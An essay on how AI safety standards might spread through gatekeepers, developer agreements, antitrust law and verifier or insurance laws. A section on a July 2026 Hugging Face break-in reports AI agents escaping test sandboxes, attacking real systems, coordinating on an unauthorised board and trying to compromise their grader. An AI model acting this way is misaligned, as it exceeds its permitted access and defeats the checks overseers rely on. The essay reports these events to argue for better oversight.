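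Browser companies also have to act on what others find. *SoK* (2023), a review of public-log systems, points out that only browser companies can stop trusting a bad authority. Website owners can complain, but they depend on these few companies to punish the authority.

### Card security after two decades

The card-security standard PCI DSS came from an agreement among gatekeepers. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB used to run separate security programmes, so a shop that took several cards could face several sets of rules. In December 2004 they agreed on one set, and in 2006 they founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it.

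The card brands usually penalise the bank that processes a shop's card payments. The bank passes the cost on through its contract with the shop, and it can also stop processing the shop's payments, which would cost most shops far more than complying.

Compliance has nevertheless been much less consistent than with website certificates. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, reported that the share of organisations it studied that met every requirement at an interim check fell from about 55 per cent in 2016 to about 28 per cent in 2019. Many companies prepare for the yearly assessment and then fail to maintain their controls. But every time a browser connects to a site, it checks for proof that the site's certificate has been logged.

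It is also harder to establish how much security improved. Heartland Payment Systems, a large payment processor, had passed its assessment before it disclosed in January 2009 that hackers had stolen card data from its network. Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies. A Visa executive argued at the time that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but if investigators can find some lapse after every breach, it doesn't show that compliance prevents breaches. Fraud statistics don't settle the question either, because chip cards and better fraud detection spread during the same years.

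PCI DSS probably made many shops encrypt card data and stop storing what they did not need. It also shows that a standard can be binding, in that companies have to take part, even though most of them fall short of it on an ordinary day.

### Which of these conditions AI shares

In both cases, adopters followed the standard because of another product's network effect. Certificate authorities log certificates because website owners need visitors who use Chrome, and shops follow PCI DSS because their customers carry cards. For AI, app stores and cloud catalogues come closest to having that kind of power over adopters.

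| | Website certificates | Card payments | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | A few browsers | Five card brands | App stores and cloud catalogues, with direct sales as a way around them |
| How they check | Software verifies a signature in about two milliseconds | Yearly audit or self-assessment | Tests of outputs, and audits for anything internal |
| Cost of replacing a supplier that fails | Very low | Usually low for shoppers | Often high for deployers |
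| Who a breach hurts | The browser's own users | Cardholders and their banks | Often people outside the transaction |

The third row may matter most. Chromium advises website owners whose certificate authority does not support logging to look for another. They can do this easily because one authority's certificates work as well as another's. But if a cloud catalogue blocked a leading AI model, some customers would have no good replacement, and they would complain to the catalogue's operator as well as to the developer.

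AI does share one helpful condition. Stark and colleagues think certificate logging spread partly because a fairly small number of authorities could do it for millions of websites, whose owners did not have to do anything. A few AI developers could likewise do most of the work of meeting a standard for thousands of deployers. Cloudflare, a large intermediary, also helped websites comply by logging all the certificates it served, even before browsers required logging. It accounted for 42 per cent of the compliant sites among the web's 10,000 most popular.

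The browsers at first required only that certificate authorities publish the certificates they issued. Cloud catalogues could similarly list a new model only if its developer had published the exact version and its test results in a public register. They could check for an entry automatically and exempt older models at first, as the browsers did with older certificates. The register would not prove that the tests were good, and it would miss models that a developer uses only internally. But outsiders could compare what different developers published and notice when one left something out.

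### The AI standards on offer

No gatekeeper has yet picked an AI safety standard for everyone else. The main candidates also do different jobs:

- ISO 42001, from December 2023, is a management standard. Accredited bodies can certify that a company follows it.
- The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is guidance on risk. *What to Make of AIUC-1* notes that it offers no direct route to certification.
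- European standards are meant to turn the duties in the EU's AI Act into technical requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025.

Adoption figures for these standards are hard to compare because adoption means something different for each. A company can adopt the NIST framework just by announcing it, so a survey would count firms that rebuilt their risk management along with firms that only mentioned the framework in a policy document. Companies can be certified under ISO 42001. Amazon's cloud division announced its certification in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. But a count of certificates would treat a company that certified one product the same as a company that certified everything. Companies could hardly comply with the European standards, because those were still unfinished.

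Buyers can use several of the candidate standards at once, whereas with rival video formats they had to choose. Zeltser advises buyers to look for ISO 42001 alongside AIUC-1, because ISO 42001 covers the company's management and AIUC-1 covers the agent. A company can also use the NIST framework to organise work that it later shows to an ISO auditor. NIST is adding more guidance, including a profile on cybersecurity and AI that it released in draft in 2025. Unless adopters have a strong reason to drop all but one standard, several may survive.

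That is less of a problem if evidence gathered for one standard also counts towards another. Katz and Shapiro find that when all products are compatible, their model has only one equilibrium, so expectations no longer determine which product wins. With full mutual recognition in the hospital example, every hospital would get the 10 points of network benefit whichever standard it chose, so it would prefer A, which would give it 15 points in total rather than 13.

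But if hospitals accept either certificate, the developer will pick the cheaper one, which may well be the less strict one. Mutual recognition therefore helps safety only when the standards are about equally strict, or when buyers accept the evidence for a particular requirement rather than the whole certificate.

### What a high certification rate can show

Suppose 90 out of 100 developers hold certificate X, and 85 of them already met its requirements before it existed. Certificate Y is held by 50, of whom 10 met its requirements beforehand. Certificate X changed the conduct of at most 5 developers, while certificate Y may have changed the conduct of 40. A high certification rate can mean that a standard is binding, that it is easy to meet, or that everybody already complied.

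Timing helps to show whether companies adopt a standard because it is binding or because the certificate is good advertising. Certificate authorities changed their practice just before Chrome's deadlines, and most of those that changed had shown little interest in doing so earlier. If AI developers rushed to get certified in the month before a large cloud catalogue started to require it, that would be good evidence that the requirement was binding. Steady growth in certification, with no penalty for going without it, would be more consistent with advertising.

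It would also help to know how many companies fail their first audit and what they have to change before they pass. An auditor that never fails anyone may have excellent clients, but it may also be selling easy certificates. Zeltser describes how this happened with SOC 2, a widely used report on a software supplier's security and other controls. Auditors competed for clients, and promises of "fast and easy" reports damaged SOC 2's credibility.

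ISO 42001 seems likely to spread further, because it is flexible and large companies already have experience with ISO audits. Wider adoption would save some paperwork, but it would not show that developers had accepted demanding limits on their models.

### A protocol that did spread

Developers have quickly adopted one AI standard, although it concerns compatibility, not safety. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to other software, such as calendars, databases and code repositories. Connecting four models to ten tools could take 40 connections without a shared protocol, but only 14 with one, because each model and tool needs to support the protocol just once. Every new tool makes the protocol more useful to every model, a network effect that safety standards mostly lack.

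The protocol makes it easier for a deployer to switch developers. A firm whose hiring tool reads CVs from a database can connect a new model to that database without rebuilding the link. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the application in which people use the model (the host) can still tie customers to its provider. The host controls which models users can select, how they log in and what they see on screen. The provider may also store an agent's memory of past work in a form that is costly to export. The paper predicts that these ties will strengthen as models get cheaper, because providers will look for profit elsewhere.

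They also count cached prompts among the ties. A provider can store a processed copy of text that a customer sends repeatedly and charge less for reusing it. By their figures, Anthropic charges 10 per cent of its normal input price for cached text, after a 25 per cent surcharge when the text is first cached, and OpenAI charges 50 per cent of its own normal price.

A rough calculation suggests that losing the cache matters much less than the size of the discount. Suppose a company sends the same 200,000-token manual with each of 1,000 requests a day, at a normal price of $3 per million tokens. Without a cache it would pay $600 a day. With the 90 per cent discount it pays about $61, and building a new cache at another provider would cost less than $1. But if the new provider has the same normal price and discounts repeated text by only half, the bill rises to about $300 a day. The customer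 in this example stays because the old provider charges less for repeated text, which a shared protocol would not change.

Easier connections can also help a careless developer, because its model can plug into the same tools as everyone else's. A safety requirement in the protocol could limit this. For example, tools could accept only agents that identify themselves and log their actions. Developers would have to comply to keep their access to the tools, much as certificate authorities log certificates to keep their access to Chrome's users. Tool makers could check compliance automatically at each connection, but they could not check how the developer trained the model.

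## Would coordination among developers work better?

Developers have knowledge that tool makers and the operators of cloud catalogues lack. OpenAI knows how it isolates a model during an experiment, and Anthropic knows what its researchers do with Claude before release. There are also few companies that train frontier models. If half a dozen of them agreed on how to contain and test a dangerous model, nobody would have to persuade thousands of hospitals, banks and software firms to insist on it.

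### A break-in with no customer

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best argument for coordination among developers. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well AI can exploit software flaws. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. About 95 per cent of them ran an internal research model. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the software grading them. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, they had first made contact with one another through a software repository that their sandboxes shared.

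Nobody was buying the research model, so customers could only have punished OpenAI afterwards, by dropping its other products. OpenAI could act directly, and after the break-in it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

Developers can also warn one another. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Claude models, too, got out of supposedly sealed cybersecurity tests and into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both trusted test environments that were not secure. If developers had to report such failures to each other, one company's discovery could help the others avoid the same mistake.

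Still, OpenAI's published safety policy covered models under development but didn't prevent the agents from escaping, so applying a rule to the right activity may not be enough to prevent an accident.

### Twelve policies, not one standard

A frontier safety policy is a company's own account of how it will test its models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first policy followed that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 there were twelve policies. METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025):

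| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights (its learned parameters) against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that trigger new safeguards | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
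| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The elements that could burden a developer most are less common. Only six companies had conditions for halting both development and deployment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

Policies that share an element can still require different things. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them. Microsoft's "high" level also covers help for experts developing a new kind of weapon. xAI wrote that it "may utilize" its thresholds and metrics. Two companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it needs stronger safeguards.

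A company can also rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reason was competition, since a developer that pauses alone falls behind its rivals.

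This worry is reasonable, since a pause by one careful company might just let a less careful one reach the same capability first. But the exception weakens the pledge most when the race is close. A developer that is eight months ahead and counts three months as a significant lead can pause for about five months. If it is only two months ahead, it does not pause at all, however dangerous its model. A joint pledge could remove the excuse if each company believed the others would keep to it.

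### Why each developer is tempted to race

El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) describes a dilemma in which the company that slows down bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. Senior employees of several leading developers acknowledged the same problem in a joint statement in July 2026, describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

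An invented example shows how strong the temptation to break an agreement can be. Developers A and B share a market worth $20 million in profit, and have agreed to test their models thoroughly before using or releasing them. If both keep or both break the agreement, they split the market evenly. If only one breaks it, it releases sooner and takes $16 million, leaving the other $4 million. Each company that breaks the agreement also causes expected losses of $4 million to both, through accidents and lost public trust.

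These are the resulting profits in millions of dollars, with A's first:

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A breaks it | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 million more by breaking the agreement, and the same is true for B. So both break it, and each earns $2 million instead of $10 million.

Now suppose some customers refuse to buy from a developer that breaks the agreement while its rival keeps it. This shifts an average of $3 million in profit to the rival. If both developers break the agreement, these customers have no compliant developer to switch to.

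| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 10, 10 | 3, 9 |
| A breaks it | 9, 3 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by keeping the agreement in either case, getting 10 rather than 9, or 3 rather than 2. Customers can deter cheating without ruining a careless developer, as long as the business they move elsewhere is worth more to it than the $2 million it gains by cheating.

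Customers have to learn of a breach before they can respond to it. Suppose they would move $6 million if they knew, but have only a 10 per cent chance of learning about a breach that happens inside the company. The expected loss is then $600,000, so both developers cheat. If an evaluator with inside access raises the chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss is $3 million, as in the second table.

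Real developers face this choice repeatedly, so they can also punish a breach by ending their cooperation, though that too depends on detecting the breach. The real market also has more than two companies. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot could stay outside an American agreement and take customers from everyone who keeps it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*'s complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

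Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the temptation is so strong. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that developers already have good reason to correct their models because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. In the example, he would expect a careless company to bear most of the $4 million loss itself and lose customers too. He may be right about faults that customers notice, but critics of the "race to the top" have pointed out that customers miss many others.

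### The promises of September 2026

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that developers first let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developer intends, before anyone developed it further. The limits could also cover computing power for training and the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement.

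Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, according to Huamani. Altman promised evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

More than 100 researchers and practitioners soon set out what would make such evaluators credible. In their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they asked for full editorial control, several evaluators with different expertise, openness about methods and access, and no other significant business between an evaluator and the company it assesses.

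Anthropic announced its first partner on the same day, 18 September, but the choice does not meet that last condition. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The American Conservative wrongly treats the deal as a $1 billion payment to Accenture, although Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly.

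President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised four layers of control:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems.
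2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing the work.

These promises cover much of what customers can't see. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not settle on a common auditor or testing method. They agreed to meet regularly and set standards later. The accord also has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

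### What developers have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction. These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Earlier in the week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published.

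OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest:

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
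| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months, with rules on which employees it can talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

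OpenAI's evaluators can examine unreleased models and training records, which no ordinary customer could demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

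For example, suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo evaluator that two supposedly separate sandboxes share a repository. Under Apollo's terms, it can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

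OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In the meantime, employees may hesitate to help outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

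The accord itself is at an earlier stage. The White House announced dates for carrying it out after meeting with the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

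So far, developers have mostly made similar promises and carried them out separately. Anthropic, for example, could give METR access without asking OpenAI. Solving the problem in the payoff table would require each company to agree to train more slowly if the other does. Neither has agreed to this, partly because of antitrust law.

### What competitors may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason" by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, including plain deals between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. An agreement to pause can look like a deal to restrict output, since its purpose is to make companies develop or sell less than they otherwise would.

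In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, finds a possible example in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but assisting the project would presumably need the other company's consent, and an agreement between competitors to restrict output could break the law.

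A rough ranking of joint safety measures looks like this:

| Joint measure | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about attacks, software flaws and accidents | Low | Technical facts, with no need to discuss prices or plans |
| Safety research and methods of testing | Low | Courts would probably weigh the benefits |
| A minimum safety standard that each company applies itself | Usually low | Depends on who writes it and whether it shuts out competitors |
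| Tests of one another's unreleased models | Uncertain | Reveals sensitive information about future products |
| Joint limits on computing power, agreed release delays or pauses | High | Resembles a restriction of output |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks they may have avoided testing unreleased ones partly because they feared regulators.

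The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output. A 2004 amendment gives similar protection to organisations that develop standards through an open, consensus-based process. The amendment doesn't protect the companies that take part, so developers couldn't shield a pause from antitrust claims by calling it a standard.

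Companies can break competition law by agreeing not to exceed a standard, even a safety standard. The European Commission fined car makers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed to do no more than the law required. An AI standard should therefore set a minimum and leave each developer free to do better.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow their work on AI. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow its own work, but object to a collective decision. Their main evidence of an agreement is a set of public statements, most from 12 September.

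Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as responding, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." He suspects that established companies want rules that keep out new ones. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, was more receptive. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, and he offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern.

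Some lawyers think even a well-designed slowdown could be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks developers should have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from them. His approach looks legally safer than asking a court to accept a pause as good for competition. A developer that wants more certainty can describe a specific plan to the department and ask for its view in advance, through a procedure called a business review.

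### The two routes compared

| | Customers, platforms and insurers | Developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Thousands of deployers, but only a few large platforms | Six signatories to the accord, with some capable developers outside it |
| Information | Mostly the behaviour of finished products | Detailed knowledge of their own work, little of their rivals' |
| Sanction | Lost sales, higher premiums or removal from a catalogue | Mostly embarrassment |
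| Training and internal use | Out of reach without an inside auditor | Within reach |
| Resistance to the strongest developer | Weak if its model has no good substitute | Weak if the agreement needs its signature |

Developers clearly know more about AI systems than deployers, platforms and insurers do, and they can change more about them. There are also fewer developers to coordinate, but this advantage is smaller than it first seems, because a few app stores and cloud catalogues can act for thousands of customers. An agreement between six companies is easier to reach than one between sixty, but it leaves more competitors outside.

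Customers and platforms have better sanctions than developers do. OpenAI gave its evaluators less than Altman had promised, with no obvious consequence for the company apart from public criticism. An app store that finds a company's fix inadequate can reject the next update, as Apple did with Grok.

Neither group can easily constrain the strongest developer. Customers who need the best model can't easily leave the company that makes it. In negotiations with rivals, that company can refuse any rule that would threaten its lead, and a standard without it would not cover what may be the most dangerous models. It might also favour rules that only a rich company can afford to follow. The American Conservative warns that pacing would produce a cartel and stifle smaller competitors. Requirements that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, but not those trying to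 reach the frontier.

### If developers write the standard and others enforce it

The two routes could work together, since developers have the information and their customers can impose sanctions. Developers, evaluators and large buyers would write a common standard for training and internal testing. An outside evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic would publish a report on each developer. Cloud platforms would list a new frontier model only if the report on its developer was satisfactory, and insurers would ask for the same report before covering companies that use the model.

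A rule like this would have given someone a reason to examine OpenAI's sandboxes before July, even though no customer was using the research model. OpenAI's commercial sales would have depended partly on how it ran its internal tests. The rule still might not have prevented the break-in, because an evaluator could have overlooked the shared repository too.

Developers would have an incentive to write an easy standard, and the accord leaves them room to do it. If each signatory adopts its own minimum internal standards in January, the operator of a cloud catalogue will have six documents to compare and no common test. Giving evaluators and buyers real votes would help make the standard stricter. It would also fit the open process that American law requires of a standards organisation, which could make the standard legally safer.

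The companies that enforce the standard would have conflicts of interest too. Google signed the accord as a developer, but it also runs an app store and a cloud catalogue, so it would decide whether to carry competitors' models under a standard it helped write. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also could not simply agree to reject the same developer, because a joint refusal by competitors can break antitrust law. Each would have to decide alone, much as Chrome announced its own rule on website certificates before other browsers followed.

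There may not be enough evaluators either. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, with no settled source of funding. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If every large catalogue required a report next year, developers might wait months for a serious evaluator or turn to a faster, less demanding firm.

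## Does a private standard need the law behind it?

The White House accord does not stop a developer from choosing the least demanding evaluator. A law could prevent this by deciding who may act as an evaluator and what evaluators must see. It would not have to state how safe a model should be, so private bodies could still write the standard.

### What a law can add

Legislators have four main tools:

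- Liability makes companies pay for harm to others, which gives deployers and their insurers a reason to care about it.
- A safe harbour protects a developer from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard.
- Licensing limits the job of certifying developers to verifiers that the state has approved.
- A mandate requires developers to buy insurance or undergo audits.

Liability can make a deployer's threat to switch models more credible. Suppose a hiring tool's mistakes cost rejected applicants $900,000 a year, but the software firm pays only $100,000 of that because few applicants sue. A fairer model would prevent the mistakes but cost the firm $300,000 more a year, so it keeps the old one. If a new law made the firm pay for half the harm, keeping the old model would cost it $450,000 a year, and it would switch.

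Liability that falls only on the deployer may not change what the developer does. In Tsoy's model of the market, deployers often respond to costlier accidents by doing more safety training themselves, while the developer does the same amount as before. The other three tools can act on the developer directly.

### Two plans for private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme built around a safe harbour. When he wrote it he was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has since turned the idea into model legislation. The scheme works like this:

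1. The government authorises private bodies to certify developers, and oversees them. It can authorise as many as it likes.
2. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.
3. A developer decides whether to take part.
4. A private body checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
5. The certified developer gets protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful harm, when users misuse its models.

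For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's model to write ransomware that shut down a hospital, the hospital could not recover its losses from the developer. It could still sue the criminal if he were found. The victims of misuse therefore bear part of the cost of persuading developers to join. The protection would not obviously have helped OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, because no customer had misused anything.

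Ball would certify companies, not individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and he notes that some legal thresholds missed the first reasoning models. A company's certificate could also cover its research practices and the models it uses only internally. He adds that a private body could pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law by exchanging it themselves.

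Early drafts of California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, show how a developer could lose such a certificate. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. A certifier would have had to decertify any model that did not meet its requirements. In one draft, a certified developer had a legal advantage only if the model held a certificate when the injury happened, so the developer would have had no such advantage against someone injured after the certificate was withdrawn.

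The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who has worked on the idea with Jack Clark of Anthropic, proposes "regulatory markets". As the Institute for Law and AI describes the proposal, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight. For instance, the government might require that a model not help an untrained person make a nerve agent, and leave each regulator to choose the tests. The government holds the regulators accountable for the results and can threaten to take away their licences.

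Hadfield's plan is better at reaching unwilling developers, because they can't decline to take part. A safe harbour like Ball's attracts developers only if the law already exposes them to substantial claims. A developer that expects to pay $12 million a year in misuse claims would spend $8 million on getting certified, but if courts rarely hold developers responsible and it expects to pay only $3 million, it would stay out.

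Protecting certified developers from misuse claims can also weaken their incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose an extra precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $2 million in misuse claims. An uncertified developer would take it, but a certified one is already safe from those claims and would save nothing by spending the money.

### When verifiers compete for customers

Supporters of both plans argue that private verifiers understand AI better than legislators do, and that competition will make them keep their standards up to date. The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which rewards verifiers for being lenient.

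Suppose certification is worth $12 million to a developer. Meeting a strict verifier's requirements would cost it $8 million, and meeting a lenient one's would cost $2 million. The developer gains $4 million from the strict certificate and $10 million from the lenient one, so it picks the lenient verifier. Other verifiers then have to relax their requirements or lose customers.

Ball's plan includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, and a government can refuse to license a lenient verifier. But lenient verifiers are hard to recognise, and if officials have to judge each verifier's technical tests, they need much of the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to supply.

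Officials could instead judge verifiers by their customers' accidents, as Hadfield's emphasis on outcomes suggests. This should work well for frequent faults, such as discriminatory hiring decisions, but badly for rare disasters. Suppose a lenient verifier certifies three developers, each with a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. There is a 40 per cent chance that none of them causes one in ten years, which would leave the verifier with a perfect record.

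### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that approves a careless developer risks its own capital, whereas a verifier risks mainly its reputation and licence. Developers could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that charged a dangerous developer too little would expect to lose money.

Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic AI risk, where he thinks insurers can do the most good. Losses from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns, and he doubts that developers would arrange the cover without government pressure.

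An example shows the gap he wants to close. A developer has $100 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an average of $250 million in damage a year. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so it would save just $50 million a year and would not take the precaution. If the law made it insure the other $400 billion, and the premium followed the risk, the precaution would also cut its premium by $200 million a year, bringing its total savings to $250 million, more than the precaution costs.

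But nobody sells a $400 billion policy. If the law required only the $20 billion or so that one company can buy, the precaution would cut the premium by about $10 million, and the developer still would not take the precaution. For a company this rich, a mandate would need backing from a mutual insurer owned by the developers or from the government. The insurer would also have to inspect the developer's work, because disasters this rare leave almost no claims data for setting a premium.

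### What California and Illinois enacted

Three American laws from 2026 put parts of these ideas into practice. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them on 9 September, SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) and AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Illinois enacted the third, SB 315, in July. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the version the state Senate passed.

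| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The state agency and the verifiers it designates | Auditors who check AI for compliance with state law | Developers of frontier models, mainly the large ones |
| Main requirement | The agency sets criteria for designating verifiers | Auditors must register and stay independent | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year |
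| Important date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Does it make developers get an audit? | No | No | Yes |
| Who chooses the standard | Each verifier proposes its methods | The auditor, from recognised industry standards | Each developer, within a list of required topics |

None of the three creates a single safety standard. All of them allow several, and they leave the choice to different people.

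SB 813's protection for developers weakened before it became law. The first version would have given developers of certified models immunity from civil lawsuits, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case, so a jury can give the audit some weight and still find the developer careless.

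The legislature also dropped the part of the bill that came closest to setting a single standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses a June draft in which a state commission would have written a minimum standard and a more advanced one. Under the final law, the agency must instead consider existing standards when it decides which verifiers qualify. Verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply, so two designated verifiers could test the same model differently.

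SB 813 became law without its liability shield, although the Institute for Law and AI wrote that the bill had failed. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first such law in the nation, but Connecticut had already enacted a pilot in the spring. The pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but not fully protect them.

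California also tries to limit conflicts of interest. A designated verifier under SB 813 can charge the company it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from judging systems they helped build, and from auditing a company if a business relationship would likely impair their independence. Accenture might not qualify to audit Anthropic under this law, because of their joint business group.

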